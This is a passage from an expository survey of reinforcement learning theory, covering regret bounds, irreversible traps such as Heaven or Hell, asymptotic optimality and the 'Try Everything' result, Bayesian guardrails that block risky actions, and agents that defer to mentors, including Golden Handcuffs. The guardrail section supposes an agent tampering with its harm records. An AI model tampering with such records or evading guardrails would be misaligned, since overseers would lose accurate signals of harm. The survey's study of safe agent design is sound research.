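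In the password example, the right password earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and the agent's estimate is 0 for every password. The opponent makes the right password the one the agent is least likely to try, so the agent does best by trying each with probability 1/N. It then loses 1 − 1/N on average and has a 1/N chance of finding its estimate wrong. The coefficient is therefore 1 − (1 + γ)/N, which stays near its maximum of 1 until γ is about as large as N. With K ordinary options, the coefficient is only (K − 1)/(4γ). If the rewards are a linear function of d known features of each action, the coefficient is about d/γ however many actions there are, because the rewards of d actions with linearly independent features determine all the others.

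Foster and colleagues proved that the coefficient limits what any method can achieve, and they gave a method that comes close to that limit. In each round, the method updates its estimate and then uses the probabilities that solve the game above. In the one-step version, its regret over T rounds is at most T times the coefficient plus γ times the total error of its estimates. For a finite set F, this total error is of order ln|F|. The remaining difference between the two bounds comes from estimation error.

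A variation on the password problem shows why the agent has to value information directly. The variation adds 20 actions that each reveal one binary digit of the right password's number but never give a reward above 0. An agent that uses them needs 20 hints and one try. An optimistic agent like R-max never uses them, because it knows they can't give a positive reward, so it tries the passwords one by one. Foster and Rakhlin prove that in a noisy version of this problem, an optimistic agent loses exponentially more reward than the method that uses the hints.

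### Linear structure is not always enough

Long sequences of decisions can be hard to learn even when the problem has linear structure. Suppose that for every state and action, the most reward the agent can still obtain is a linear function of d known features, so the agent has only d unknown numbers to find at each step. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) showed that the agent can still need exponentially many samples. As Foster and Rakhlin state the result for learning by trial, every method can have regret that grows exponentially in d or in the number of steps H, whichever is smaller. To find the d numbers, the agent needs to know the best obtainable reward from at least a few states. It can observe that reward only if it acts well all the way to the end, which is what it is trying to learn. *An Exponential Lower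 Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) showed that the agent can need exponentially many samples even if the best action is always better than the others by a fixed margin.

The difficulty disappears under either of two stronger assumptions. If nothing is random, regret of order d is possible, ignoring factors that depend on H. If the transition probabilities are themselves linear in the features, Foster and Rakhlin give a method with regret of about H√(d³T) over T episodes, regardless of the number of states.

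Even with enough feedback, an agent may need an infeasible amount of computation to find a good strategy. In *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) studied a linear problem that an agent can learn from a moderate number of trials. They proved that the computing time must still grow exponentially with the number of features and steps, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard for computers.

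### Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

Nearly all these guarantees for acting require one of the agent's hypotheses to describe the environment correctly and completely. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, which is far more complex than anything the agent could compute. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities can give a fairly good description of its movements and the objects it handles, but not of the people around it, whose behaviour may also change in response to the robot.

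In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis gives each action a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In each round, the environment may follow any distribution from the set, and which one it follows may depend on the agent's past behaviour in ways that hurt the agent. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by the corridor or by the lift. One hypothesis says that the corridor works at least 70 percent of the time, depending on who is in the way, and that the lift works at least 60 percent of the time. The best guaranteed success rate is 70 percent, and Appel and Kosoy measure regret against that figure.

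This is a weaker standard than the usual one. If the lift works 95 percent of the time, a robot that always takes the corridor has no regret under this hypothesis. But several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent has to do nearly as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the robot's set also contains the hypothesis that the lift works at least 90 percent of the time, the robot has to discover that this is true. A wrong hypothesis about people is still a danger, because the guarantee holds only if at least one hypothesis in the set is true.

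In this framework, total prediction error still grows at most logarithmically with the number of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy's method works like a betting market, with an imaginary bettor for each hypothesis. It sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more than that total, which is impossible. The total prediction error is therefore at most ln(2N/δ) for N hypotheses.

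Predictions with low error relative to a true hypothesis can still overestimate rewards. For example, if the hypothesis is that an action's reward is at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 agrees with the hypothesis but is too high. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards, which keeps the total overestimation small.

The method chooses actions using a version of the decision-estimation coefficient adapted to sets of distributions. The upper and lower bounds on regret are further apart than in the standard theory. If prediction errors grow slowly enough, the bounds still determine whether the agent can learn, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than T raised to some fixed power below 1.

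For Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret over T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), with rewards scaled so that an episode's total is about 1. With 20 states, two actions and 20 steps, reducing the average loss to a tenth of the total reward takes up to about 640 million episodes, compared with 80,000 when a single set of probabilities describes the environment completely. The method is also too slow to run on large problems, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast method can reach regret of order √T.

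## A first move that cannot be undone

In the corridor, an agent that chose the wrong door lost one attempt and could take the other door next time. Now suppose an agent faces two identical buttons, and only its first press counts. From then on, one button gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other gives 0. Marcus Hutter described this *Heaven or Hell* problem in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The left button leads to heaven in one possible environment and the right button does in the other, and the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in.

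An agent that always presses left collects every reward in one environment and nothing in the other. If it presses left with probability p, its expected total over m steps is pm in one environment and (1 − p)m in the other. The highest expected total it can guarantee in both environments is m/2, which it gets by setting p = 1/2. Its regret is then also m/2, however large m is.

Before the first press, every observation is equally likely in both environments, so an agent that waits for a year still has only even odds of guessing which one it is in. The reward after the press reveals the environment with certainty, but by then the agent has nothing left to decide, so the learning window has no finite length.

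### How the usual guarantees leave this case out

Hell is a *trap*, a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which it can no longer do well. The guarantees in the earlier cases assume that there are no traps or do not count the loss they cause. The doctors could go back to either treatment with the next patient. An agent that starts afresh after every episode loses one episode to the wrong button and presses the other from then on. For an agent on one unbroken run, the bounds depend on the diameter, which is infinite here because no strategy leads from hell to heaven. The bounds therefore guarantee nothing. Hutter adds that pure prediction does not have this problem, because a wrong forecast does not change what happens next.

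A standard test problem called HeavenHell removes the difficulty. *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a T-shaped grid with heaven and hell at the two ends of the crossbar and a priest at the foot who can tell the agent which is which. Heaven and hell may swap places between episodes. The best strategy is to walk away from both, consult the priest and then go to heaven. An agent can learn this strategy because it has a source of information and can start over many times.

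Other guarantees, such as Kakade's limit on bad steps, allow traps but measure the agent's shortfall only against what it can still achieve from its current state, so an agent already in hell has none. Hutter thought it fairer to count the wrong button as one wrong decision than as m lost rewards, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. That may be a reasonable way to assign blame, but the agent's owner still loses the m rewards.

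### Optimal in the long run

In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter used this way of judging to define *asymptotic optimality*. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, restate the definition. Let V^π(h) be the discounted reward that an agent with strategy π can expect after history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V\*(h) be the most that any strategy could expect from there. The agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

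V\*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1, where h_t is its history up to step t. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of these differences over the first t steps goes to zero. Suppose an agent knows which of two options is better but still uses the worse one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 such choices in a million steps, so it is weakly optimal. It is not strongly optimal, because each of these choices costs as much as the one before.

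The definition of asymptotic optimality sets no deadline and does not penalise a disastrous start. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the extreme example of an agent that jumps into a trap and counts as asymptotically optimal from then on.

Yet an agent that maximises expected reward under its prior can fail even this standard, as AIXI does. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, credits Laurent Orseau with showing in 2010 that AIXI explores too little. The agent in the earlier example never tried option B, but Cohen and colleagues give a version in which the agent explores at first and then stops. Option A again pays 0.5, but option B either pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never pays. The prior probability is one half that B never pays and one quarter that it pays from step 0, with the remaining quarter spread over later starting steps. The discount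 is again 10 percent per step. At step 0, trying B once and returning to A if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying B, so the agent should explore. But if it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that B never pays is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.46. The agent therefore uses A for ever, even if B begins to pay at step 1,000.

A bad prior can do much more damage. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for almost any strategy that earns something, however poor, there is a prior that makes a Bayes-optimal agent follow it. Suppose a mediocre rule pays 0.1 per step, and the agent starts out believing that any departure from it has a 95 percent chance of leading to hell and a 5 percent chance of leading to heaven. Departing has an expected value of 0.05 per step, so the agent keeps to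 the rule and never gets evidence that could change those odds.

### Thompson sampling and recoverable mistakes

An agent can avoid getting stuck in this way by adding some randomness. In *Thompson sampling*, it draws an environment at random from its posterior, follows the best strategy for that environment, and then draws again. It has to follow each strategy long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted reward. When rewards lose 10 percent of their value per step, 44 steps cover 99 percent of the total.

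Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the agent's expected shortfall then goes to zero in every environment on a countable list. In the example with options A and B, the environments in which B eventually yields a reward still have a combined probability of 1/103 after the failed try at step 100. Sooner or later the agent draws one in which B should already be yielding rewards, and it tries B again. If B still yields nothing, the agent wastes the rest of that stretch on B, although the first failure has already refuted the environment it drew. Such mistakes become less and less likely but never stop, so Thompson sampling is optimal on average but not in the strong sense. Cohen and colleagues report that a later agent, Inq, achieves strong optimality, at least when the discount rate is constant. Inq explores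 more often when it expects to learn more from exploring.

None of this limits regret, which compares the agent with one that acted well from the beginning. Leike and colleagues therefore add a *recoverability* condition, which compares two agents at step t. One has followed the best strategy from the start, while the other has behaved as badly as possible for t − 1 steps and now switches to the best strategy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values goes to zero as t grows. In such environments, and with a suitable discount, the average regret per step of any agent that is optimal on average goes to zero. Heaven or Hell fails the condition because the difference is 1 at every t.

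Whether an environment is recoverable depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose every mistake takes 20 steps to repair, with no reward in the meantime. If each step counts 10 percent less than the one before, the agent loses 88 percent of its future value during a repair, however late the repair comes. The environment is then not recoverable, even though every mistake can be repaired. It is recoverable if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, which Leike and colleagues suggest, the agent loses only about 1 percent during the same repair after a million steps.

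### Why trying everything is fatal

Thompson sampling, Inq and similar agents never stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues proved that any asymptotically optimal agent must keep exploring, and that this exploration will eventually destroy or incapacitate it. Their one assumption about the true environment, called *No Heaven*, is that the agent's expected value never approaches the maximum of 1. The agent may receive the top reward infinitely often, but it cannot reach a point where it receives nearly the top reward all the time.

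Consider a robot that passes an open stairwell every day and never drives into it. The proof compares the true world with a rival world that is identical until the robot drives in, after which it gets the maximum reward for ever. The robot has the same experiences in both worlds, so it stays out in both. In the rival world, it could always get a value of 1 by driving in, but its actual value remains below 1 by some margin. The difference does not go to zero, so the robot is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

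A strongly optimal robot must therefore drive into the stairwell at some point. If it survives, there is another rival world in which the second drive brings the reward, and another in which the third does. The same argument applies to any finite course of action that a computer could carry out, in any kind of situation that a computer could recognise and that keeps recurring. The agent must try every such course of action infinitely often in every such kind of situation. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

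If a certain course of action in some recurring situation would destroy the agent with probability at least ε, the agent's chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, that is less than 1 percent after 500 tries, and it approaches zero as n grows. So, with probability 1, either the agent is eventually destroyed or such situations stop occurring. In the second case, Cohen and colleagues call the agent *incapacitated*. For weakly optimal agents, the proof requires the dangerous situation to recur in some fixed share of all steps.

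### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem does not specify when an agent will run its fatal experiment. The lemma requires infinitely many tries but allows any delay between them, so a particular agent might run for centuries first.

People could try to get around the No Heaven assumption by promising an agent nearly maximal reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues reply that an agent able to recognise such a promise could stop exploring, which would amount to freezing its strategy. They also note that the asymptotically optimal agents known so far try everything even when such reward is available.

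Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it cannot reach destruction. They accept that the word is too strong for a chess program, which also cannot destroy itself, and apply it to advanced agents in the physical world. Such agents would have to lose much of their normal freedom before none of their actions could destroy them. The definition of destruction is left open on purpose, because the theorem holds for any event. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything.

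A more serious objection is that the standard of optimality is unreasonable. One of the authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great height, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question. He was right not to jump. People have good reason to expect the laws of physics to hold tomorrow, but an asymptotically optimal agent must also do well in computable worlds where those laws change overnight. An agent with sound background knowledge can behave well without testing everything. But in unfamiliar situations that this knowledge doesn't cover, the agent still has to choose between missing a better strategy and risking a disaster.

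A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring when exploration no longer seems worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. How well it makes this choice depends on its prior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) notes that AIXI's prior may help it avoid traps or lead it into them.

Some exploration is also safe by any ordinary standard. A person who orders an unfamiliar dish in a restaurant doesn't know whether it will taste good but can be confident that it isn't poisonous. To explore like this, an agent must already be confident that nothing irreversible will follow, and under some priors that confidence builds very slowly.

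### Confidence that nothing will ever go wrong

Suppose a system has worked without failure for n days. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), also by Hutter, compares how confident an agent should be, under several priors, that the system will work tomorrow and that it will never fail.

Laplace's rule assumes that the system has a fixed daily failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely in advance. After n days without a failure, the probability of a failure tomorrow is 1/(n + 2), and the probability of another k days without one is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. By the same rule, the chance of another 5,000 years of sunrises is about one half, and the chance that the sun will rise for ever is zero, however many times it has already risen.

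An agent can avoid this by giving half of its prior probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. After n days without a failure, its confidence that the system will never fail is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 99 percent after 98 days. But this prior assumes that any failures occur at a constant rate, so it gives no weight to the possibility that a system works perfectly until a particular date and then fails, as many people feared their software would on 1 January 2000.

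The *Solomonoff prior* includes such systems. It is a simplicity prior over everything a computer could simulate, so "works until day N, then fails" has a weight that depends on how short a program can specify N. After n clean days, the probability of a failure on the next day is, up to a constant factor,

2^(−K(n)),

where K(n) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs n. For most n this is at most about 1/n, so short-range confidence usually grows about as fast as under Laplace's rule. It dips on days with simple numbers. As Hutter remarks, the agent fears doom on day 2²⁰ more than on a comparable random day.

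The chance that the system will *ever* fail is roughly the sum of these terms over all later days. It goes to zero, but Ebtekar and Cohen, citing earlier work by Cohen and Hutter, explain that it can do so more slowly than any computable function, because short programs can specify enormous numbers. If a 20-bit program outputs 10¹⁰⁰, a failure on day 10¹⁰⁰ has a weight of about one in a million, and no shorter run of clean days can remove it. To bring the total doubt below 2^(−k), the number of clean days has to exceed every number that a k-bit program can output, apart from constant factors. The largest such number grows faster than any computable function of k.

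An agent with this prior may therefore soon become confident about the next week but remain unsure about the distant future for longer than anyone could calculate. The more weight it gives to the distant future, the more this doubt affects its choices.

### Bounding harm while several theories remain possible

An agent may not need to settle which theory is true before it acts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose checking each action against several plausible theories and blocking it if the risk of harm may be too high. Suppose three theories remain:

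| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 percent | 1 percent |
| B | 25 percent | 20 percent |
| C | 5 percent | 90 percent |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 10 percent. If C is true, this is a dangerous underestimate.

The simpler bound applies when observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the true theory is on the list. The agent multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm under that theory, then uses the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product. Here the products are 0.007, 0.05 and 0.045, so it uses B's estimate of 20 percent. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, and from then on no theory with a lower harm estimate can have a larger product. The chosen estimate is then at least as high as the true risk. The proof guarantees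 that the agent eventually reaches this point but doesn't establish when, and the agent can't tell whether it has, though in this example it has not if C is true.

A deployed agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are not independent. Bengio and colleagues give a second bound for this setting. The data may never single out the true theory, but with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. The agent ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it kept. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, the agent drops theory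 C when α = 0.1 and estimates the risk at 20 percent. When α = 0.01, it keeps theory C and the estimate is 90 percent.

In Heaven or Hell, both theories keep a probability of one half, and each implies that a different button is certain to cause harm. The bound is therefore 100 percent for both buttons, so the agent presses neither, which keeps it out of hell but also means it never earns anything.

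Bengio and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an experiment with an "exploding bandit". The agent has ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list specifies which features add to the reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. An episode lasts up to 25 steps but ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the options with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Before each action, a *guardrail* blocks any option whose estimated risk is above a chosen limit.

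In 10,000 episodes per setting, the performance of the guardrail based on the second bound depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. A guarantee of 95 percent confidence requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is well within the cautious range. Even a guardrail given the true risks allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 percent per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

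The larger values of α also failed where the risk was high. The estimate was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50 percent. Overall, the bound still held in most cases, but mainly because the guardrail overestimated the risk of safer actions.

In larger problems, nobody can list all the theories or calculate their posteriors exactly, and the agent doesn't know the prior of the true theory, which it needs to choose α. The data must also contain information about harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether the harm signal means that harm has occurred or just that someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, no amount of data can show which theory is right. A small enough α keeps both under consideration, so the agent can avoid tampering with the records even the first time, if tampering itself counts as harm.

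Some theories that fit all the data may still treat harmless actions as dangerous, which could make the agent too cautious. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this caution, but suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

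## An agent that can ask a mentor

In Heaven or Hell, the agent can't find out which button to press by watching or waiting, but it can by asking a single question of a *mentor* who knows the answer. A mentor (some papers say "advisor") is a person or trusted system that the agent can ask what to do. Unlike a reward, advice can warn the agent about a dangerous action before anyone takes it. But mentors have limited time, so the agent needs a way to decide when a question is worth asking.

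### Knowing what it knows

To ask at the right moments, an agent must recognise what it doesn't know. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) made this a formal requirement in *Knows What It Knows*. In each round, the learner receives a case and either predicts the answer or replies "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it sees the answer. The run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the chance of failure may be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" replies must stay below a fixed limit, even if an opponent picks the cases.

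In one of their examples, a bar has ten regular customers. One of them, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either man is and wants to predict from the people present whether there will be a fight. Ten customers can form 1,024 different groups, so a learner that memorises the outcome for each group may have to say "I don't know" 1,024 times. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. A learner that keeps a list of the remaining pairs can make a prediction whenever they all imply the same outcome. Otherwise, it says "I don't know" and is told whether there was a fight. This rules out at least one pair, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times.

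Never guessing can require a very large number of questions. In the earlier problem with 1,048,576 passwords, a program that always predicted "wrong password" made only one error. A learner that isn't allowed that error has to say "I don't know" up to 1,048,575 times. Li and colleagues give a similar example in which the correct answer is yes only if certain facts are all true. With 40 facts to choose from, a learner that guesses makes at most 41 errors, while one that never guesses may need about a million answers. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes a later compromise, studied by Sayedi and colleagues, in which the learner may make a fixed number of errors. Allowing one error would remove the need for questions in the password problem, but even one may be too many for an agent near a trap.

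Li and colleagues designed their framework for agents like R-max, which explore whatever they don't know. In an environment with traps, an agent that can tell what it doesn't know can instead hold back and let a mentor decide.

### Delegating to an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for an agent that can delegate to an advisor in a Markov decision process with traps and no fresh starts. In each round, the agent either chooses an action itself or lets the advisor choose. When the advisor chooses, the agent sees both the action and the state that follows. The agent begins with N hypotheses, each of which describes the environment and how the advisor behaves in it.

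Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. Kosoy also assumes that in every state, the advisor has a probability greater than some number q of taking an action that is best in the long run. Kosoy calls such an advisor "sane", but it may still perform badly. For example, if ten actions are available and all are safe, an advisor that picks among them at random is sane for any q below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would do no better than chance, so the agent has to learn to outperform its advisor.

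It uses Thompson sampling with an added safety check. Before each action, the agent checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action in the current state. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor. In Heaven or Hell, the advisor would press only the left button under one hypothesis and only the right button under the other. Neither button passes the check, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's press takes it to heaven.

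The agent also drops any hypothesis whose posterior probability falls below a threshold η. Otherwise, a hypothesis with almost no support could block a good action for a very long time. However, the agent has a chance of order ηN of dropping the true hypothesis, and then its safety check may fail.

Let γ be the discount factor, so that the agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With regret scaled so that 1 means losing everything, Kosoy's bound is, up to a constant factor,

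[N⁶ · ln N · (1/q + A) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and τ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can cost. The number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its average loss falls to a tenth, while the bound on delegations rises tenfold.

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but the number of hypotheses has a large effect. With ten hypotheses, two actions, q = 0.1, τ = 10 and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound on the average loss falls to a tenth of the maximum only if the agent looks about three trillion steps ahead. There is at least an 80 percent probability that such an agent delegates no more than about five million times in its whole run, or once in 600,000 steps of that horizon.

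In an earlier post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy also allowed for "corrupt" states, in which neither the rewards nor the advice can be trusted. The advisor has to avoid these as well. Kosoy conceded that this requirement is unrealistic for humans and makes the theory unsuitable for an AI system meant to prevent catastrophes, since it assumes that the advisor can already avoid all of them.

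### Safe in the limit or safe throughout

In the post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the "Try Everything" proof, imagined an agent that correctly interprets all evidence about what people would want on reflection. Such an agent could learn almost any goal, so some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a tiny but positive chance that they would produce exactly that sequence. So nobody can prove that the agent will be safe for its entire lifetime with probability 1.

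The agent could still be safe *asymptotically*, meaning in the long run, because the share of flipped bits settles at a very low level, which a competent learner should cope with. Cohen was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, and wanted to know whether designers could aim for any guarantee stronger than asymptotic safety.

One commenter suggested a PAC-type bound, under which the agent is within ε of the best by time T, except with a probability that shrinks as T grows. The commenter thought this was probably possible in Markov decision processes but not in general environments. Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning is already safe in more than the asymptotic sense. A reader asked whether the agent only repeats what it has seen a human do in the same state. Kosoy answered that the agent only has to be confident that the advisor *could* take the action, which it can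 infer from what it has seen in other states.

The cosmic-ray argument rules out only guarantees with probability exactly 1, and it rules them out for any computer. A PAC bound allows a small chance of failure, so the argument doesn't affect it. But a bound that takes effect at time T gives no protection before then, and an agent that doesn't yet know where the traps are needs protection from the start. Kosoy's bound covers the whole run because the agent delegates to the mentor while it is unsure.

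Kosoy proposed extending the result beyond finite Markov decision processes by assuming that the advisor never strays so far from the best course that getting back would take too long. A sceptic objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately. That seems plausible for a robot that tidies a house, but less so for one that performs surgery.

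### Multiplying the chances of survival

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of hypotheses and has to calculate a posterior over them. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced the list with a measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, began with agents that only have to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. The reward μ_t at step t is the probability that the agent's action causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

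μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. If each step is 99.9 percent safe, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 37 percent. A small average regret per step is therefore not enough. The total regret over all T steps has to go to zero as T grows.

The agent never observes these rewards, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor, who shows what they would do in the present situation. To apply the answer elsewhere, the agent relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. If m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, then for any other situation s′,

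|μ_t(s, m(s)) − μ_t(s, m(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. Suppose a doctor says that a 3.0-millimetre spot on an X-ray needs no treatment. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, following the same advice for a 3.1-millimetre spot changes the chance of avoiding disaster by at most 0.001. If the risk rises abruptly at 3 millimetres, then the two spots are not really similar, and a good measure of distance has to place them far apart.

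Plaut and colleagues proved that with local generalization alone, any method will, in the worst case, either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent must also know a limited set of decision rules that includes the mentor's. A set with a small VC dimension d is sufficient if the situations are spread out enough, which Plaut and colleagues ensure by requiring that no group of situations be more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed reference distribution. Without that condition, even the simple temperature rules from the antibiotic example can fail, because an opponent could always choose a temperature between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes", then make the agent's guess wrong. If an opponent may choose the situations freely, the set of rules needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which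 is the number of errors that an opponent can force even the best learner to make.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to agents that also have to earn rewards. At each step, a default learning method proposes an action. The agent then finds the situation most similar to the present one in which the mentor recommended that action. If the distance between the two situations is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, follows the advice and remembers it. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random on some steps, so that the default method can keep learning.

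Suppose the default method proposes "no treatment" for a 3.1-millimetre spot, and ε is 0.2 millimetres. The agent goes ahead if the mentor has recommended no treatment for a 3.0-millimetre spot. If the mentor has recommended no treatment only for spots smaller than 2 millimetres, the agent asks.

The proof that this works has three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions because each one turns a harder problem into an easier one:

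1. *Learning from a sample of answers.* Since the mentor's rule is in the known set, a learner that sees the mentor's answer after every step makes only about d·ln T + 1/σ errors in T steps. If it sees the answers to only k steps chosen at random, it makes about d·ln k + 1/σ errors on those steps, and about T/k times as many overall.

2. *Making each error nearly harmless.* A wrong proposal gets past the familiarity check only if the mentor has recommended the same action within a distance of ε. By local generalization, the error then adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. The total added chance is at most Lε times the number of errors.

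3. *Turning safety into reward.* Imagine that the agent and the mentor each start from the same state and act for T steps. Plaut and colleagues apply the result about catastrophes to the chance that the agent ends up in worse states than the mentor. Each departure can cost up to T steps of reward, so the total regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on catastrophes. If that bound goes to zero, so does the average regret per step.

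Unlike Kakade's measure, this regret keeps growing if the mentor goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell.

### How many questions it takes

The threshold ε involves a trade-off. A smaller one makes each error less dangerous, but the agent needs more answers before it has one close to every situation. If n numbers describe a situation, covering all the possibilities takes about 1/εⁿ answers. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The total regret and the number of questions are then both of order

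T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the set of rules and the range of situations. With these factors left out, the formula gives:

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions in a million steps | Run length at which one step in ten needs a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 steps |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10²² steps |
| 100 | 934,000 | 10²⁰² steps |

With one dimension, the agent asks on about 3 percent of a million steps. With a hundred, it asks on 93 percent, so the mentor still makes nearly all the decisions. Plaut and colleagues call the agent self-sufficient because its rate of asking goes to zero in every case. But with ten dimensions and one decision per second, an agent would have to run for about 300 trillion years to reduce its questions to one step in ten. The guarantee of good performance improves just as slowly, because the bound on average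 regret shrinks at the same rate.

The mentor's speed also matters. A panel of experts that can answer 100 questions a day would need about ten and a half months to give 32,000 answers, nearly 15 years to give 534,000 and more than 25 years to give 934,000. The agent may have to wait for each answer before it can safely continue.

These are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer questions. The numbers are large mostly because the agent has to learn about so many different situations, not because some errors are irreversible. According to Plaut and colleagues, Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for agents with infinitely many possible states and no irreversible errors. An initial collection of the mentor's past decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions, because the agent wouldn't have to ask about the whole range of situations.

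Plaut and colleagues consider their method unready for practical use. The version they fully specify requires a very large amount of computation. It also needs perfect measurements of distance, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. Nobody yet knows how to build a system that can do this.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent uses the Solomonoff prior and works in any computable environment, without assuming a measure of similarity. It avoids danger by being pessimistic about new events. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of rewards between 0 and 1, the agent expects more of the same. Anything new could bring a reward of −L, while even the best outcome can't exceed 1, so the agent has little to gain from trying it. The name "Golden Handcuffs" refers to this reluctance.

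The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Two triggers make it hand control to a mentor:

- *Low expectations.* If the expected value of the best available strategy falls to −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. This is certain to happen when the agent sees a chance of at least 2/(L + 1) that all later rewards will be −L. For L = 999, that is a chance of 0.2 percent.
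- *Scheduled exploration.* At step t, the agent starts a session with a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3). The session lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, which gives the agent time to see whether the mentor's strategy pays off.

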